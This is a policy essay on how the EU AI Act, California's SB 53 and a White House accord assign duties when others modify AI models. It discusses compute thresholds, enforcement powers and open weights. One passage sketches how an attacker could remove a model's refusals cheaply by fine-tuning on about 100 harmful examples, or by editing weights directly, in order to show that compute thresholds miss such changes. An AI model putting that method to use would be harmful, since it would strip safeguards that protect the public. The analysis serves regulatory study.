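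Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the duties on copyright and the training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes the weights of such a model has all the duties, even though it can no longer control the copies.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the main ones:

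- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain access to it. Under the Act, this can include source code.
- Article 93 lets it require corrective measures.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

Fines for model providers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The Commission had not previously raised a recall over specific incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

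Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR used two and a half people for eleven weeks to study one question at one company. With 2.5 people per study, the unit could run about 14 such studies at once if it did nothing else.

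A provider also can't hand over what it doesn't hold, such as logs that a cloud host or a customer keeps. A recall would work well for a model that its developer serves, but it could remove only those copies of published weights that someone within the EU's reach controls.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider too if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

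The new provider's duties cover only its modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider also takes on the stricter duties.

Consider someone who wants to remove the refusals from an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate for training is

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

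The original training took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23 operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10^23.

The attacker fine-tunes the model on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers. If each example has 500 tokens and the model sees it five times, the job processes 250,000 tokens and takes about 1.2 × 10^16 operations. The threshold is 20 million times higher. The ratio would be the same for a model with 400 billion weights, because the number of operations and the threshold both grow in proportion to the model's size. Editing the weights directly to remove the refusals might need no training.

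Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the same model on its 5,000 letters. At 600 tokens each and three passes, it processes 9 million tokens, 36 times as many as the attacker. Both stay far below the threshold, but by this measure the hospital has changed the model more. The amount of computing used is a poor guide to whether someone has removed a model's safeguards, though it is a reasonable guide to whether they have built a much more capable model.

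The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it took. That argument is strongest for a model whose developer relied on refusals to keep the risk acceptable. But *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the EU's AI Office expected very few downstream developers to fall within the rules.

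If the attacker isn't a provider, the guidelines don't specify who must ensure that the modified model complies. Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider remains responsible. An exception may apply if whoever modified the model markets it under their own name or trademark. An uploader who renames the model might fall under this exception, but the guidelines don't settle this.

Even this leaves little protection for the model with 8 billion weights. The model is well below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If its developer used an open-source licence, the developer's remaining duties under these rules are the copyright policy and the training summary, and neither requires the model to refuse anything. The original developer of a model with 400 billion weights trained on the same data would have to assess and reduce systemic risk before publication, while it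 still controlled the weights. It would be sensible to include the risk that someone removes the refusals.

Orrick advises providers to use contracts that require customers to report modifications, accept audits and cover any resulting fines. A company that licenses its model to a few hospitals can do this, but a developer that publishes weights loses the open-source exemption if its licence restricts the freedom to use, modify or share the model. The guidelines allow reasonable safety terms that restrict especially dangerous uses, but the developer usually won't know when someone breaks them.

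The guidelines also don't say whether several small modifications count together. Orrick recommends that a company keep a running total of the computing it uses on a model. A total would still be hard to keep when a model passes through several unrelated intermediaries that each know only about their own work.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a computing threshold. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting their own later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model of this kind. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

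Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Large developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

SB 53 has no general exemption for open weights, so a large developer that publishes a model's weights must report on it as it would on a hosted model. Someone who removes the model's refusals has none of these duties unless they have trained a model on the same scale themselves.

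| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main parties covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Companies that signed |
| Outside scrutiny | Commission can demand access | Large developers disclose their use of outside evaluators | Six companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |
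| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None |
| Someone else's small fine-tune | Usually doesn't make the modifier a provider | Not covered | Not covered |

### Upstream, downstream or wherever control lies

Upstream developers are the easier group to regulate. They are few, have money and expertise, and can act before a model spreads. Only they can filter the pretraining data, and they decide whether to publish the weights. Williams and colleagues therefore expect rules for upstream developers will have to cover the risks of later modification.

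But an upstream developer can't foresee every modification. If it is liable for all of them, it may forbid useful ones, and the hospital could lose the right to fine-tune a model on its letters. A regulator with power only over the upstream developer also couldn't intervene directly when a downstream change defeated the developer's safeguards.

Downstream duties fall on the developer who changes the model and knows what the change is for. That developer can also test the finished model, which the original developer may never see. Williams and colleagues suggest duties such as testing for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents.

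Downstream developers, however, range from individuals to large corporations and are spread across the world. Many don't know enough about the original model to judge what their changes might do. If every hospital that fine-tuned a model had to run a full safety evaluation, most would probably give up. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend voluntary guidance first, with targeted duties for downstream developers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

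Lawmakers could also leave both groups to existing liability law. This would avoid new burdens on small developers, but courts would usually act only after someone had been harmed. A victim might also be unable to prove which version of a model was involved or who had altered it.

A better general rule is to give each duty to the party that controls the relevant step. A fine-tuning provider can screen data and test the result. A company that hosts a model can filter requests and keep logs, and a hospital that runs its own copy can decide who uses it. Each can show an auditor what it did, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on a developer's account of what it hoped others would do.

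If the law applies this rule only after release, a developer could escape most of its duties by publishing the weights, since it would no longer control how anyone used them. The law should therefore treat publication as a step the developer controls, and require worst-case testing before it. The developer should remain responsible for the decision to publish even after others control the copies.

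Companies can also share control of a model. Anthropic trains the model that AWS runs on Bedrock, and each could blame the other for a missed attack. Regulators would need to require such companies to record who runs each safeguard and who must report its failures.

For people who deliberately remove safeguards, a rule based on what the altered model does would work better than one based on the amount of computing used. The EU has had such a rule since 2 December 2026, when an amendment to the AI Act banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent, 高 reports. A similar rule for other dangerous abilities would be harder to write, because a model without refusals can also help a security team investigate an attack. The rule could cover only models whose abilities had crossed a published danger threshold, and exempt approved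 research and defense.

Such a rule would still be hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader in another country. Regulators can more easily find the hubs that distribute the altered model and the companies that host it. They can require them to act on a confirmed report, but would still be unable to reach someone running a private copy.
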